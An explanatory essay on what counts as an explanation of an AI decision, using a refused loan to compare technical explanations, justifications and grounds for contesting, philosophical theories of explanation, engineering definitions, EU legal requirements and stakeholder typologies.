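# What counts as an explanation of an AI decision: audience, content and purpose

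## Why can one AI decision call for several different explanations?

Lenders, employers, universities and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a place on a course or a benefit. People who receive these decisions often want an explanation, and some laws entitle them to one. Computer scientists have built a field called explainable AI, or XAI, to produce explanations. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, trace the name to a 2016 call for research by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Philosophers and lawyers work on the same subject, often under names such as justification or the duty to give reasons. The word "explanation" covers all of this, and two people who ask for one may want different things.

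### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies for a loan with a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults (debts not repaid as agreed). The lender uses a model, a mathematical function that its developers fitted to the records of past borrowers. The model takes in features, recorded facts about the applicant such as income, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the risk of default on the new loan. For this applicant it returns 0.8. Tajouri and colleagues, who devised these figures, don't specify the lender's threshold, the score above which it refuses a loan. If the threshold is 0.5, the lender refuses this one.

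The applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me?" The lender could reply with the model's arithmetic. The model's average output is 0.4. The two defaults add 0.3, the low income adds 0.2 and the stable job takes off 0.1:

0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.8

This breakdown comes from SHAP, a procedure that divides a model's output among its features.

The lender could also cite its credit policy. In Tajouri and colleagues' version, the policy is meant to keep applicants from taking on a financial risk they cannot bear, and the lender bases its cut-off on statistical models and regulatory guidelines. A more practical reply would name the change that would have led to approval, such as having an income of at least 1,200 euros a month and no default in the past year.

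The lender could also open its file and let the applicant look for evidence of an error. One of the two defaults might belong to somebody with a similar name. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. The first is wrong feature values, such as a default recorded against the wrong person. The second is disagreement about the same person among models that have equally good support. The third is evidence that the model neglected and that would overturn the result. An applicant whose defaults came from a short illness, and who has since paid every debt on time, may have evidence of the third kind.

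All four answers can be true at once, but each is useless to someone. A developer who suspects a fault in the model learns nothing from the credit policy. The arithmetic doesn't help an applicant who thinks 0.5 is an unreasonable threshold, because it explains only the 0.8. And if one of the defaults actually belongs to a stranger, advice to earn another 300 euros a month doesn't address the error. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, someone who looks for a way to qualify next time accepts the decision as correct, while someone who contests it maintains that it is wrong.

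The 0.3 that SHAP assigns to the defaults is their share of the gap between this applicant's score and the average. Subtracting it from the applicant's score gives 0.5, but that does not show that the applicant would have narrowly been approved without the defaults. To find out what the model would return for the same person without them, somebody has to run it on the changed inputs.

People do make this kind of mistake. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card at some point and had no training in machine learning. Each saw the case of an applicant for a higher credit limit whom a model had scored at 31. The participants looked at three explanations of the score, one at a time, and tried to answer four questions from each:

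- Which three features had the biggest impact?
- Did a given feature help or hurt?
- What would happen to the score if that feature went up?
- What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50?

No single explanation could answer all four questions, but the participants rarely concluded that information was missing and instead assumed an answer. Four of the nine read the features' contributions as directions for change, which is close to the subtraction above. When shown the smallest set of changes that would have produced a better score, seven of the nine assumed that the features to be changed were the most important ones in the original score.

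Nine interviews show that the mistake happens but give little evidence of how often. Putting all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct it, because participants tended to settle on one explanation and read the others as confirming it. In an online follow-up with 316 participants, Xuan and colleagues tested a chatbot that told people when an explanation could not support their inference and then offered one that could. Participants became significantly better at recognising unsupported inferences. So a lender that sends an applicant every available explanation may still not have answered the applicant's question.

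### Dimensions and layers

A full description of an explanation must specify three dimensions: its audience (who receives it), its content (what information it contains) and its purpose (what it should enable the recipient to do).

An explanation can have three kinds of content. A technical explanation describes how a system produced its output. A justification argues that a decision is acceptable under some norm or standard. Grounds for contesting are facts that someone could use to challenge the decision and, if it is wrong, get it reversed.

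These are two different divisions, and they are easy to mix up because both come in threes. The layers divide up one of the dimensions, content. Audience and purpose are separate matters, which a speaker still has to settle after choosing a layer. The four answers about the loan fit together like this:

| Answer | Layer of content | Audience it could suit | Purpose it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
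| The defaults added 0.3, the income 0.2 | Technical explanation | A developer | Checking the model |
| The credit policy limits risk to borrowers | Justification | The applicant or a regulator | Judging whether the refusal is acceptable |
| 1,200 euros a month and no default in the past year would have meant approval | Technical explanation | The applicant | Qualifying next time |
| One of the defaults belongs to someone else | Grounds for contesting | The applicant or an adviser | Reversing the refusal |

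There are four answers but only three layers because the arithmetic and the 1,200-euro answer both describe how the lender's system behaves. The 1,200-euro answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. It differs from the arithmetic mostly in its purpose, which is to give the person recourse, meaning steps they could take to change their own situation and get a different decision.

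The same content can serve more than one purpose. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance for organisations from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists six types of explanation for decisions that involve AI. One of them, the "rationale explanation", gives the reasons that led to a decision. According to the guidance, people can use this explanation to challenge the decision if they find the reasoning flawed, or to work out what to change if they find it sound.

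A single counterfactual will not both guide recourse and help establish discrimination. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a counterfactual is useful for recourse only if it varies something the person can change, such as work experience. The counterfactuals that help establish discrimination vary things the decision maker should not have used, such as race, and people mostly cannot change those. If a lender sends only the 1,200-euro answer, the applicant does not learn whether a different ethnic background would also have led to approval.

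It makes sense to treat "grounds for contesting" as content, because the wrong entry in the file is there whether or not anyone complains about it, and a lender can disclose or withhold it like any other information. It could also be called a purpose, since the other two layers can supply such grounds too, for instance when the arithmetic shows a contribution from a default that never happened. Writers in the field draw the lines differently. Huang and Grote list justification, recourse and contestability as three purposes. By justification they mean the defence of using a model at all, for everyone it affects, whereas Tajouri and colleagues mean reasons for accepting a particular decision.

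The ICO divides the audience into staff who use the system and must pass on its results, people whom the decision affects, and auditors or outside reviewers. The audience changes the wording and the level of detail even where the layer stays the same. For a developer, Tajouri and colleagues give each feature's numerical contribution and measures of the model's accuracy. For the applicant, they write that the payment history includes a missed credit card payment and that the income is below the required level. They add that this version may not persuade the applicant, because the applicant still doesn't know who set the required level or why.

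### The output and the decision

The model's output is the number 0.8, and the decision is the refusal. In this example a rule turns the output into the decision, but the lender chose that rule, and in many organisations a person decides what to do with the output. Tajouri and colleagues remark that most so-called decision tools only produce a recommendation, which somebody can follow or ignore. The distinction is less clear in legal language. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines terms in the EU's AI Act, counts "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as outputs of an AI system.

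An explanation of a model's output may not explain the decision. SHAP can account for the 0.8, but not for why the lender set the threshold at 0.5 or why a loan officer who could have made an exception did not. Huang and Grote note that a decision is harder to contest when a human has the final say, because the human may misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one. Anyone who wants to object then has to understand both the model's prediction and the human's reasoning. Under the ICO's guidance, organisations should make clear how and why the human reached the judgement wherever human involvement is meaningful.

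Sometimes one company produces the AI output and another makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Such a customer may have to ask one company about the score and the other about the refusal.

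Under the AI Act, the provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells the credit model and a bank runs it on applicants, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use can be both. The applicant is the affected person, the one the decision concerns. The Act's list of definitions uses the phrase "affected persons" but doesn't define it.

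### What a technical explanation covers, and when it arrives

A local explanation covers one output, as the arithmetic for this applicant does, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. In the loan example, a global explanation would be that, across all applicants, recent defaults affect the score most, income second and job stability least. An applicant could not tell from that ranking how the model reached their own score.

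An explanation also depends on when it is given. A lender can publish the general workings of its scoring before anyone applies, but it can explain this applicant's score of 0.8 only after the model has produced it. Lawyers call these ex ante and ex post explanations. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on the regulation of AI in the public sector, observes that policy texts calling for explainability often don't specify whether explanations should be local or global, or whether they should come before or after the decision.

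How hard it is to explain a decision depends on the model. Some models are simple enough to read directly. A lender could score people with a short formula that adds points for each default and subtracts points for income, and anyone with the formula could see how a score came about. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. To explain a black box, developers use an explanation method, a procedure such as SHAP that extracts information about the model's behaviour from outside. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) warn in *Get Your Act Together* that after-the-fact explanations like these may distort how the model reached its result, whereas an explanation that comes straight from a readable model is faithful by design.

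### One word in two disciplines

In computer science, an explanation is usually something that software produces about a model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes explainability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation. Gyevnar and colleagues define a system as explainable if its output comes with a second, automatically generated output that has the form of an explanation. The lender's software would meet that definition by printing the sum above. In law, an explanation is something that an institution owes to a person, so that the person can understand the decision, dispute it, and know whom to hold responsible. The ICO gives the primary aim as "justifying a particular result" to the individual, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the Dun & Bradstreet case that merely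 communicating an algorithm is not enough. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, reports a similar distinction in writing on English public law, between explanations of how an authority made a decision and reasons why it did.

Tajouri and colleagues find no definition of "explanation" in the AI Act or in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The AI Act defines 68 terms, including "deep fake" but not "explanation". Gyevnar and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, saw two risks. Engineers might treat a property of their software as all that the law requires and leave wider harms unaddressed. Legislators might overestimate what explanation methods can do and write requirements that no method can meet.

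## How have philosophers and engineers defined the parts of an explanation?

Philosophers of science were taking explanations apart decades before lenders used machine learning. Most of their examples come from the natural sciences, but one of their schemes fits the refused loan well. In his book *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Every why-question, in his view, has three parts:

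- The topic is the fact that the questioner wants explained.
- The contrast class is the set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind, with the topic among them.
- The relevance relation is the kind of connection that an answer must have to the topic.

The theory is pragmatic in that a question's wording usually doesn't specify the contrast class or the relevance relation. These depend on who is asking and what that person wants to know.

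### What "Why did you refuse me?" leaves open

The topic of the applicant's question is that the lender refused this application. The applicant could have any of several contrasts in mind:

- Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? The score of 0.8 was above the threshold.
- Why did you refuse me rather than my colleague, who earns the same? Suppose the colleague has no defaults. Then the defaults are the answer and the income is not, even though the low income added 0.2 to the score.
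- Why did you refuse me rather than offer a smaller loan? The score may have nothing to do with it. Perhaps this lender doesn't make smaller loans.

The relevance relation is also open. The applicant may want to know which entries in the file raised the score, or which policy the lender was following. If the applicant wanted the policy and the lender explains how it calculated the score, the explanation is true but answers a different question with the same wording.

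Van Fraassen writes a question as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives that answer claims that P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A stands in the relation R to P and X. If the lender refused the colleague as well, "Why me rather than my colleague?" has no direct answer, and the lender should correct the assumption behind it.

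A case from Finland shows how an explanation depends on the contrast it addresses. In *What to explain when explaining is difficult* (2021), Asghari, Birner and colleagues describe a man whom the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan, although he had no negative credit record. The company first replied that it had no obligation to justify the decision. Further investigation showed that it had relied on statistical probabilities. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman, lived in an urban area or spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. His income and individual credit rating were not relevant factors. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice as discrimination, with a fine of 100,000 euros if the company continued. If the company had told him that his statistical rating was too low, it would have explained why it refused him rather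 than approved him. But only an explanation of why it refused him rather than a Swedish speaker with the same finances would have revealed the discrimination.

### Hempel's argument and Achinstein's act

Van Fraassen was reacting to an older theory that has no place for a questioner. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published it in 1948, and *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) describes it as what people consider the first theory of explanation. Its name is the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek word for law. On Hempel's account, as Salmon recalls in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, an explanation is an argument. The premises are true and include at least one law of nature, and the event to be explained follows from them. If the lender's rule stands in for the law, the argument about the loan is short:

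1. The lender refuses every applicant whose score is above 0.5.
2. This applicant's score is 0.8.
3. So the lender refuses this applicant.

The argument's validity doesn't depend on who reads it, which has the advantage that a lender can't turn a bad explanation into a good one by finding a reader who believes it. But a valid argument with true premises can still fail to explain. Suppose the applicant applied on a Tuesday. The lender does refuse everyone who applies on a Tuesday with a score above 0.5, and the refusal follows just as well from that rule, even though the day of the week had nothing to do with it. The standard example in philosophy is salt that somebody has put under a spell. All such salt dissolves in water, but the spell doesn't explain why.

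Hempel's model also has trouble with the direction of explanation. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the shadow, yet most people would say that the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. Van Fraassen answers with a story in which a host tells his guest that he put up a tower in 1930 and made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. A servant later tells the guest that the host chose the height so that the shadow would cover a certain terrace at sunset. If the servant is right, the shadow explains the height. Similarly, a threshold of 0.5 explains why a lender refused a third of its applicants, but if the lender chose 0.5 in order to refuse about a third, its target refusal rate explains the threshold.

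Peter Achinstein's 1983 account begins with the act of explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* list it as another influential pragmatic theory. On this account, a speaker explains something by making a statement intended to make it understandable. The speaker means to achieve this by getting the audience to know that the statement correctly answers their question. A lender that prints the arithmetic only to satisfy an inspector is therefore not explaining anything to the applicant, even if the applicant gets a copy. Software has no intentions of this sort, so on Achinstein's account whoever decides to send its output does the explaining.

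Achinstein requires the speaker to believe that the answer is correct. A speaker who believes a wrong answer and gives it has still explained, though badly. Achinstein's theory therefore needs a separate test for whether an explanation is good.

### Why an audience is not enough

Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory doesn't restrict the relevance relation. For any two true statements, A and B, a questioner could have in mind a relation that holds only between A and B, which would make A the only possible answer to "Why B?" The theory would therefore let almost anything explain almost anything. One of their examples asks why John F. Kennedy died on the date he did. If the questioner has astral influence in mind, a true description of the planets at Kennedy's birth counts as the explanation.

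Van Fraassen said that a factor must be scientifically relevant before the context can single it out, and some philosophers think that Kitcher and Salmon misread him. Kitcher and Salmon argue that anything can count as an explanation unless van Fraassen constrains what is relevant. They add that constraints strong enough to prevent this would force him to admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observations, which he denies. Both wanted objective standards of explanatory power. According to *The Pragmatics of explanation*, Salmon looked for them in causal processes and Kitcher in the way a theory unifies phenomena.

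We can judge an explanation of a loan decision without settling what makes a scientific theory good. "Because you applied on a Tuesday" is true of the applicant, and someone might accept it. It fails as an explanation because the same application would have had the same result on a Wednesday, which the lender can check by running the model again. So even a definition relative to an audience must require that the facts cited are true and that they mattered to the result in the way the explanation implies. The audience can choose which facts it wants to hear about, but only from among those that mattered. If an explanation cites the lender's policy, the lender must actually have followed that policy.

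### Definitions with slots

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, a claim that seems relative to a context can sometimes stop being relative once someone states what it depends on. For example, "The defaults explain the refusal" is true for some questioners and false for others, but "The defaults explain why the lender refused this applicant rather than the colleague" is either true for everyone or false for everyone.

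Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do before anyone builds it, do something similar. The requirement "the system must be explainable" is too vague for them to use, so several groups have written definitions with a variable for each thing a project has to specify.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives an early definition. An explanation of X for a target group G is a representation of information that makes any representative member of G understand X after processing it. Their example is a car's navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. The message log contains the reason, but an average driver can't read it. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident gives the same information in a form the driver can use. Because only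 representative members have to understand, an explanation for average drivers still counts even if one driver has never learned to read a map.

Bohlender and Köhl also distinguish understanding something from feeling that one has understood it. The distinction matters because people may fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions, as did the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed about credit scores. One could test understanding by what a person can do afterwards, such as fix a bug. Bohlender and Köhl are wary of this test because an engineer who has been given the fix can apply it without understanding the bug.

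Their definition requires accuracy, though this is easy to miss because the requirement is in the word "information", which they use only for what is true. They can distinguish a faithful explanation from a made-up one because a representation can be inaccurate.

Later the same year Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, a paper that Bohlender and Köhl both co-wrote, added a slot for the context and another for the aspect of X that the explanation addresses. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. They concluded that a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A in a context C, if and only if some entity E can enable A to understand X by giving A a body of information I. For the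 loan:

- S is the credit model, and X is how it arrived at 0.8.
- A is the applicant, and C is reading a letter at home with no time pressure.
- E is the loan officer who writes the letter, and I is what the letter contains.

If any of these changes, the system may no longer count as explainable. Chazette and colleagues found that the literature varied a good deal on what should be explained, including a system's reasoning, its internal parameters, its decisions, its accuracy and the information it has about the user. A lender could meet the definition for the model's accuracy but not for the individual score.

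*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and merges them into the most detailed version so far. This version allows one system to explain another. In the paper's example, Bob tries to order coffee from a smart machine, gives up, and later, somewhere else, learns from an app on his phone that the machine was being cleaned. Many lenders likewise have to explain scores that they buy from somebody else. Unlike Köhl and colleagues, Leue and colleagues require an explanation only to contribute to the recipient's understanding, not to produce all of it.

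Leue and colleagues ask for much more in one respect, because their final definition admits only "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding. Such information may be available about a system that engineers specified in full, but it is harder to get about the system's surroundings. They concede that a completely correct model of the context is a problem, because any such model idealises. A lender could prove that its formula gives 0.8 for this file, but not much about why people with two defaults tend to default again. Making correctness part of the definition also means that a slightly inaccurate explanation isn't an explanation, and that one explanation can't be called more accurate than another. It seems better to treat accuracy as a separate requirement that an explanation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

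Many engineers work without any such definition. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of 105 studies, found that only 56 defined explainability, either explicitly or implicitly. The review defines self-explainability as a system's ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour while it is running, and only 24 of the studies were about this ability.

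### Buchholz on means and ends

Philosophers have also produced a definition with slots to fill. Buchholz's means-end account, published in *Synthese* in 2023, starts from the principle that a rational person adopts the means that further their ends. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, quotes the resulting aim for explainable AI, which is to provide "instruments that produce explanations of topic t for stakeholder s". The topic is the aspect of the model that needs explaining, and the stakeholder is the recipient. Together they define the end, which determines which instruments, or explanation methods, are suitable.

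This means that one can choose the wrong method. An applicant with no technical background who asks why the loan was refused has no use for a detailed account of the model's internal processes, however accurate it is. The right method also depends on the question, since the same person can ask more than one. An applicant interested in machine learning may ask both why the lender refused the loan and how the model works internally, and these questions call for different methods.

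Boge objects that topic and stakeholder give only the proximate aim of an explanation, and leave open why anybody wants it. He cites a conference where attendees had to choose between a human surgeon whose patients have a 15% risk of dying and a robot surgeon with a 2% risk, where nobody knows how the robot works. All but one chose the human. Explaining the robot would make its workings clearer, but the ultimate aim would be to get patients to consent to the more reliable method, or to save lives. If a company's software ranks a job applicant last because she is a Black woman, the ultimate aim of explaining the ranking is to establish who is responsible. Boge concludes that the ultimate aim varies with the context in which people use the system, rather than with the individual stakeholder.

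Buchholz partly anticipates this. The full version of the account adds a goal g that the explanation is supposed to serve, and this goal may have nothing to do with knowledge. Boge is right that the goal needs stating separately, but the refused loan is a problem for his claim about context. Two people refused by the same lender on the same day are in the same context but can have different goals. One may want to qualify next year, while the other wants the decision reversed.

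The table compares the definitions slot by slot. The column for Leue and colleagues gives their final version.

| Slot | Köhl and colleagues | Chazette and colleagues | Leue and colleagues | Buchholz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is explained | X, with respect to an aspect Y | An aspect X of a system S | X, which may belong to another system | Topic t |
| Recipient | Any representative of a target group G | Addressee A | A representative R of a target group G | Stakeholder s |
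| Source of the explanation | Means M | Entity E | Means M of the explaining system | Instrument |
| Circumstances | Context C | Context C | Separate contexts for the explanation and the event | No slot |
| Purpose beyond understanding | No slot | No slot | Goal θ | Goal g |
| Contrast | No slot | No slot | No slot | No slot |
| Accuracy | No slot | No slot | Provably correct | No slot |

All four definitions include a recipient, but not everyone thinks that explanations of AI should always start with one. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the usual picture, in which methods deliver explanations to particular stakeholders in particular contexts, "crucially incomplete" because it leaves out coordinated research into how trained systems are organised inside. The definitions could cover this research by counting the researchers as the recipients, but that would help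 little in deciding what to explain, since the researchers don't yet know what they will need to understand.

None of the four columns includes van Fraassen's contrast class. An engineer can add it by writing "why the applicant was refused rather than the colleague" in the slot for what is explained, but none of the definitions prompts this. A specification could therefore have every slot filled and still lead to a letter that addresses the wrong contrast.

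### Adding to what the recipient believes

Slots list what an explanation depends on without describing what it does to the person who receives it. A formal pattern from work on self-explaining machines attempts this. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, set it out using a model M of how a system behaves, a set of beliefs B about the situation, and a target T, the event that puzzles somebody. The addressee A has their own model and beliefs, M_A and B_A, and T does not follow from them. The explainer, working from its own model and beliefs, supplies an explanation X such that

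M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left. So an explanation is what one must add to the addressee's beliefs to make the puzzling event follow from them.

An applicant who knows that the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, but has no particular belief about their own score, can't deduce the refusal from that rule alone. The statement "your score was 0.8" supplies the missing premise. An applicant who already knew their score would learn nothing from that statement and would need a different X for a different T, such as how the score came to be so high.

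Sometimes the addressee holds a false belief that X has to replace. The applicant may think that the file is clean, like the file of a friend who was approved. The statement "your file contains two defaults" contradicts this belief, so it can't simply be added to what the applicant already believes. Dominik and Drechsler write this as M_A, B_A ⊕ X ⊨ T, and call X a counterfactual explanation because it contradicts what the addressee believes about the facts. The statement about earning 1,200 euros is counterfactual in a different sense, because it describes a change to the input.

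The pattern is close to Hempel's model, except that the recipient's beliefs supply most of the premises from which the event follows. It also has the problem of irrelevant premises, which is worse here because the recipient's premises may be false. For example, an applicant might wrongly believe that the lender refuses everyone who earns less than 1,000 euros. Given that belief, the refusal follows from the statement "Your income is 900 euros". The statement is true and satisfies the applicant, but it confirms a mistake about how the lender decides. The formula as written even allows X itself to be false.

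Any protection has to come from the explainer. Dominik and Drechsler assume that the explainer has complete knowledge of the system's specification, tests and code, while the addressee's understanding may be partial or wrong. They generate explanations from structured descriptions of intended behaviour, which developers write in the form "given this state, when this happens, then that follows". This is practical for processors and ordinary software. But an explanation taken from a specification describes what the system should do, so it is accurate only to the extent that the system follows the specification. Nobody writes such a specification for each combination of income and defaults in a credit model, because the model's behaviour comes from the records of past borrowers.

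### Keeping a record of the evidence

Another way to protect accuracy is to record where each statement in an explanation came from, as Zhong (2026) proposes in *GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations). Zhong borrows two terms from research on knowledge management. Sense-reading is interpreting information one has received, and sense-giving is conveying meaning to someone else. Meaning can change when an analyst interprets the evidence about a system, when the analyst gives an account of it, and when a recipient with a different background interprets that account.

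The framework sorts the operations behind an explanation into five roles:

1. Interpreting the data covers what the features mean and which of them could change.
2. Interpreting the model means reading off rules or parameters that the model actually uses.
3. Interpreting the output means recording what the model returned, for this input or for others that the analyst tried.
4. Post-hoc analysis is any additional procedure, such as computing SHAP values or searching for a counterfactual.
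5. Aggregation selects and words the findings for the recipient, and may not add new claims.

Every claim gets a record of its source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it relies on, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. The lender's statement that 1,200 euros a month and no default in the past year would have led to approval might have a record like this:

- The source is the model's scores for altered versions of the application.
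- The operation is a search for changes that bring the score below the threshold.
- The scope is this applicant and the current version of the model.
- The assumptions are that the threshold stays at 0.5 and the rest of the file stays as it is.
- The limitation is that nobody has checked whether this applicant could earn 1,200 euros.

Zhong similarly points out that the search behind a counterfactual can be fully traceable while evidence that the person could make the change is missing. The counterfactual then doesn't answer a question about what to do. The framework marks necessary but missing evidence as unresolved, along with a human expert's unstated judgement and any rationale that nobody can trace to a source. If a loan officer refused the applicant on a hunch and a chatbot wrote the letter afterwards, the record would mark the reason for the refusal as unresolved.

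Zhong's framework also brings back the contrast class. It describes the question by its type, target, contrast and any constraints, so the analyst has to state the "rather than" part of the question. The audience affects only how the analyst selects and words the findings. For a given question and context, the evidence is the same whoever asks. Kitcher and Salmon's objection requires this separation, because a recipient's preferences cannot change what the evidence supports.

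Zhong states that a method's fit with the framework does not establish that the explanation is correct, faithful, useful or understood. A SHAP value can have a complete record and still mislead the applicant who reads it. There is also little evidence for the framework so far. Zhong alone assigned the roles to existing methods, and it is not yet known whether others would assign them the same way.

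### Explanations as answers, for legal use

Anyone comparing explanation methods with a law has to choose among these definitions. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) had to do so before scoring methods against the EU AI Act in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They count at least five definitions in the literature, each from a different strand of philosophy. The 2021 survey that traces the subject to Hempel and Oppenheim lists five traditions: causal realism, constructive empiricism (van Fraassen), ordinary language philosophy (Achinstein), cognitive science, and naturalism and scientific realism. It classes all except causal realism as pragmatic.

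Sovrano and colleagues take their definition from ordinary language philosophy, where explanations are "answers to implicit or explicit questions" that help someone understand the thing explained. They chose it over two alternatives because it comes closest to how lawyers treat explanations.

The law doesn't generally require an explanation to fit the individual recipient's mental model. An explanation need not be in the recipient's native language if another language is legally binding, and it may address a category that the law defines, such as the average patient or customer. The average customer serves the same purpose as Bohlender and Köhl's representative driver. Both let an organisation write one explanation for many people, though it won't work for some of them. The addressee-belief pattern would be hard to use as a legal test because a lender can't know what each applicant believes.

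Sovrano and colleagues reject the other alternative, restricting explanations to causes, because legal explanations may go beyond causes. When an applicant asks which rule entitled the lender to refuse, the answer is a reason from the credit policy and does not describe anything that happened inside the model. A definition limited to causes would exclude that policy, whereas a definition in terms of questions includes both the policy and the model's arithmetic as answers to different questions.

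That breadth has a drawback, because a false answer can also make somebody think they understand. Sovrano and colleagues assess accuracy separately by checking each method for faithfulness, which for them includes leaving out features that had no influence on the output and including all those that did. If a model discriminates, an explanation that correctly shows the discrimination counts as faithful. They do not assess the final wording of explanations, arguing that legal requirements typically concern content and reasonable clarity, while presentation varies between cultures, sectors and organisations.

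## Who is the explanation for, and what do they need it for?

All four definitions in the previous section include a recipient, and two also include a purpose. To specify these for the refused loan, one has to know who might ask for an explanation and what they would do with it. Researchers usually begin with the recipients and sort them by role or expertise.

### Sorting people by role

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles that someone can have in relation to a machine learning system. One of their examples is a loan application:

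- Creators build or own the system. They may work for the lender or for a software firm.
- Operators enter the applicant's details and receive the output. Here they are the staff who deal with customers.
- Executors make the decision. Here they are senior staff at the lender.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom the decision affects, here the applicant.
- Data-subjects are the people whose records the creators used to train the model, such as past applicants.
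- Examiners audit or investigate the system. For a loan they would be staff of the financial regulator or the ombudsman, although the paper lists these under a second "executors" heading, apparently by mistake.

The employee who tells the applicant about the refusal is only an operator in this scheme, because senior staff decided in advance what should happen at each score. If the applicant asks why the threshold is 0.5, the employee may not know.

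A lender could easily forget the data-subjects, the past borrowers whose records the model uses. They never see this applicant's score, but they may object to the lender using their records to refuse other people, and may ask it to delete those records. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that people may want to know, before they ask, whether deletion would change the model. A nearest-neighbour model scores an applicant by looking up the most similar past borrowers, so deleting a record changes the model immediately. A neural network stores what it learned in a large set of internal numbers, so it stays the same until somebody retrains it.

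Examiners often review a decision long after it was made. Someone who investigates the refusal a year later needs the explanation the system would have given on the day. The lender must either have stored that explanation or be able to reproduce it exactly, which can be very expensive if the model has kept learning since.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) divides stakeholders into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts the same five for work on the AI Act. The names can mislead, because the "user" in a loan decision is the loan officer, not the applicant. A "deployer" is the person who decides to bring a system into use, such as a hospital manager, whereas in the AI Act the deployer is usually the organisation.

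From more than 100 publications, Langer and colleagues collected nearly thirty things that people are supposed to want from explainable AI. For example, developers want to check that a system works as intended, and affected parties want it to be fair. The list does not include challenging a decision. Most of the publications claim that explanations help satisfy these wishes but don't test it. Where a publication didn't state who had a wish, Langer and colleagues mostly used common sense to assign it to a group of people. The list is therefore better evidence of what researchers think people want than of what people actually want.

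### Separating what people know from what they need

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) noticed a similar gap in earlier surveys, which drew mainly on computer science. They also object that defining people by role combines what they know with what they need. The label "consumer" of a model covers both a doctor and a patient, who probably couldn't use the same explanation. An auditor without a developer's training may need the feature-by-feature detail that role lists reserve for developers. Ranking people from novice to expert doesn't solve this, because it leaves out what they know from their own lives.

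Suresh and colleagues describe a person's knowledge by its kind and its subject. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. The subject can be machine learning, the data domain (here, credit) or the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings in which people encounter the system. The applicant may never have studied credit scoring but may be the only person who knows that one of the defaults is somebody else's. A campaigner may know little about the model but a lot about redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

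They describe needs separately from knowledge. Behind almost everything lie two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- complying with regulations
- deciding how to act on the output
- justifying an action to others
- finding out how one's data is used
- learning about the domain
- contesting a decision

Tasks are the lowest level, and one task can serve several objectives. For example, working out how reliable the 0.8 is would help a loan officer decide how much weight to give it, and would help the applicant argue that the lender should not have relied on it.

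Suresh and colleagues could describe the people and needs in 58 papers with this vocabulary, so it is expressive enough, but it is less clear how a lender would use it. Nine combinations of knowledge and subject, times seven objectives, makes 63 cases, and no lender would write a separate letter for each. The lender also knows who is an applicant and who is an auditor, but not what they have studied or lived through. Roles seem good enough for deciding who may see which records, but they are a poor guide to what a letter should contain. That depends more on what the person is trying to do, which the lender can ask them.

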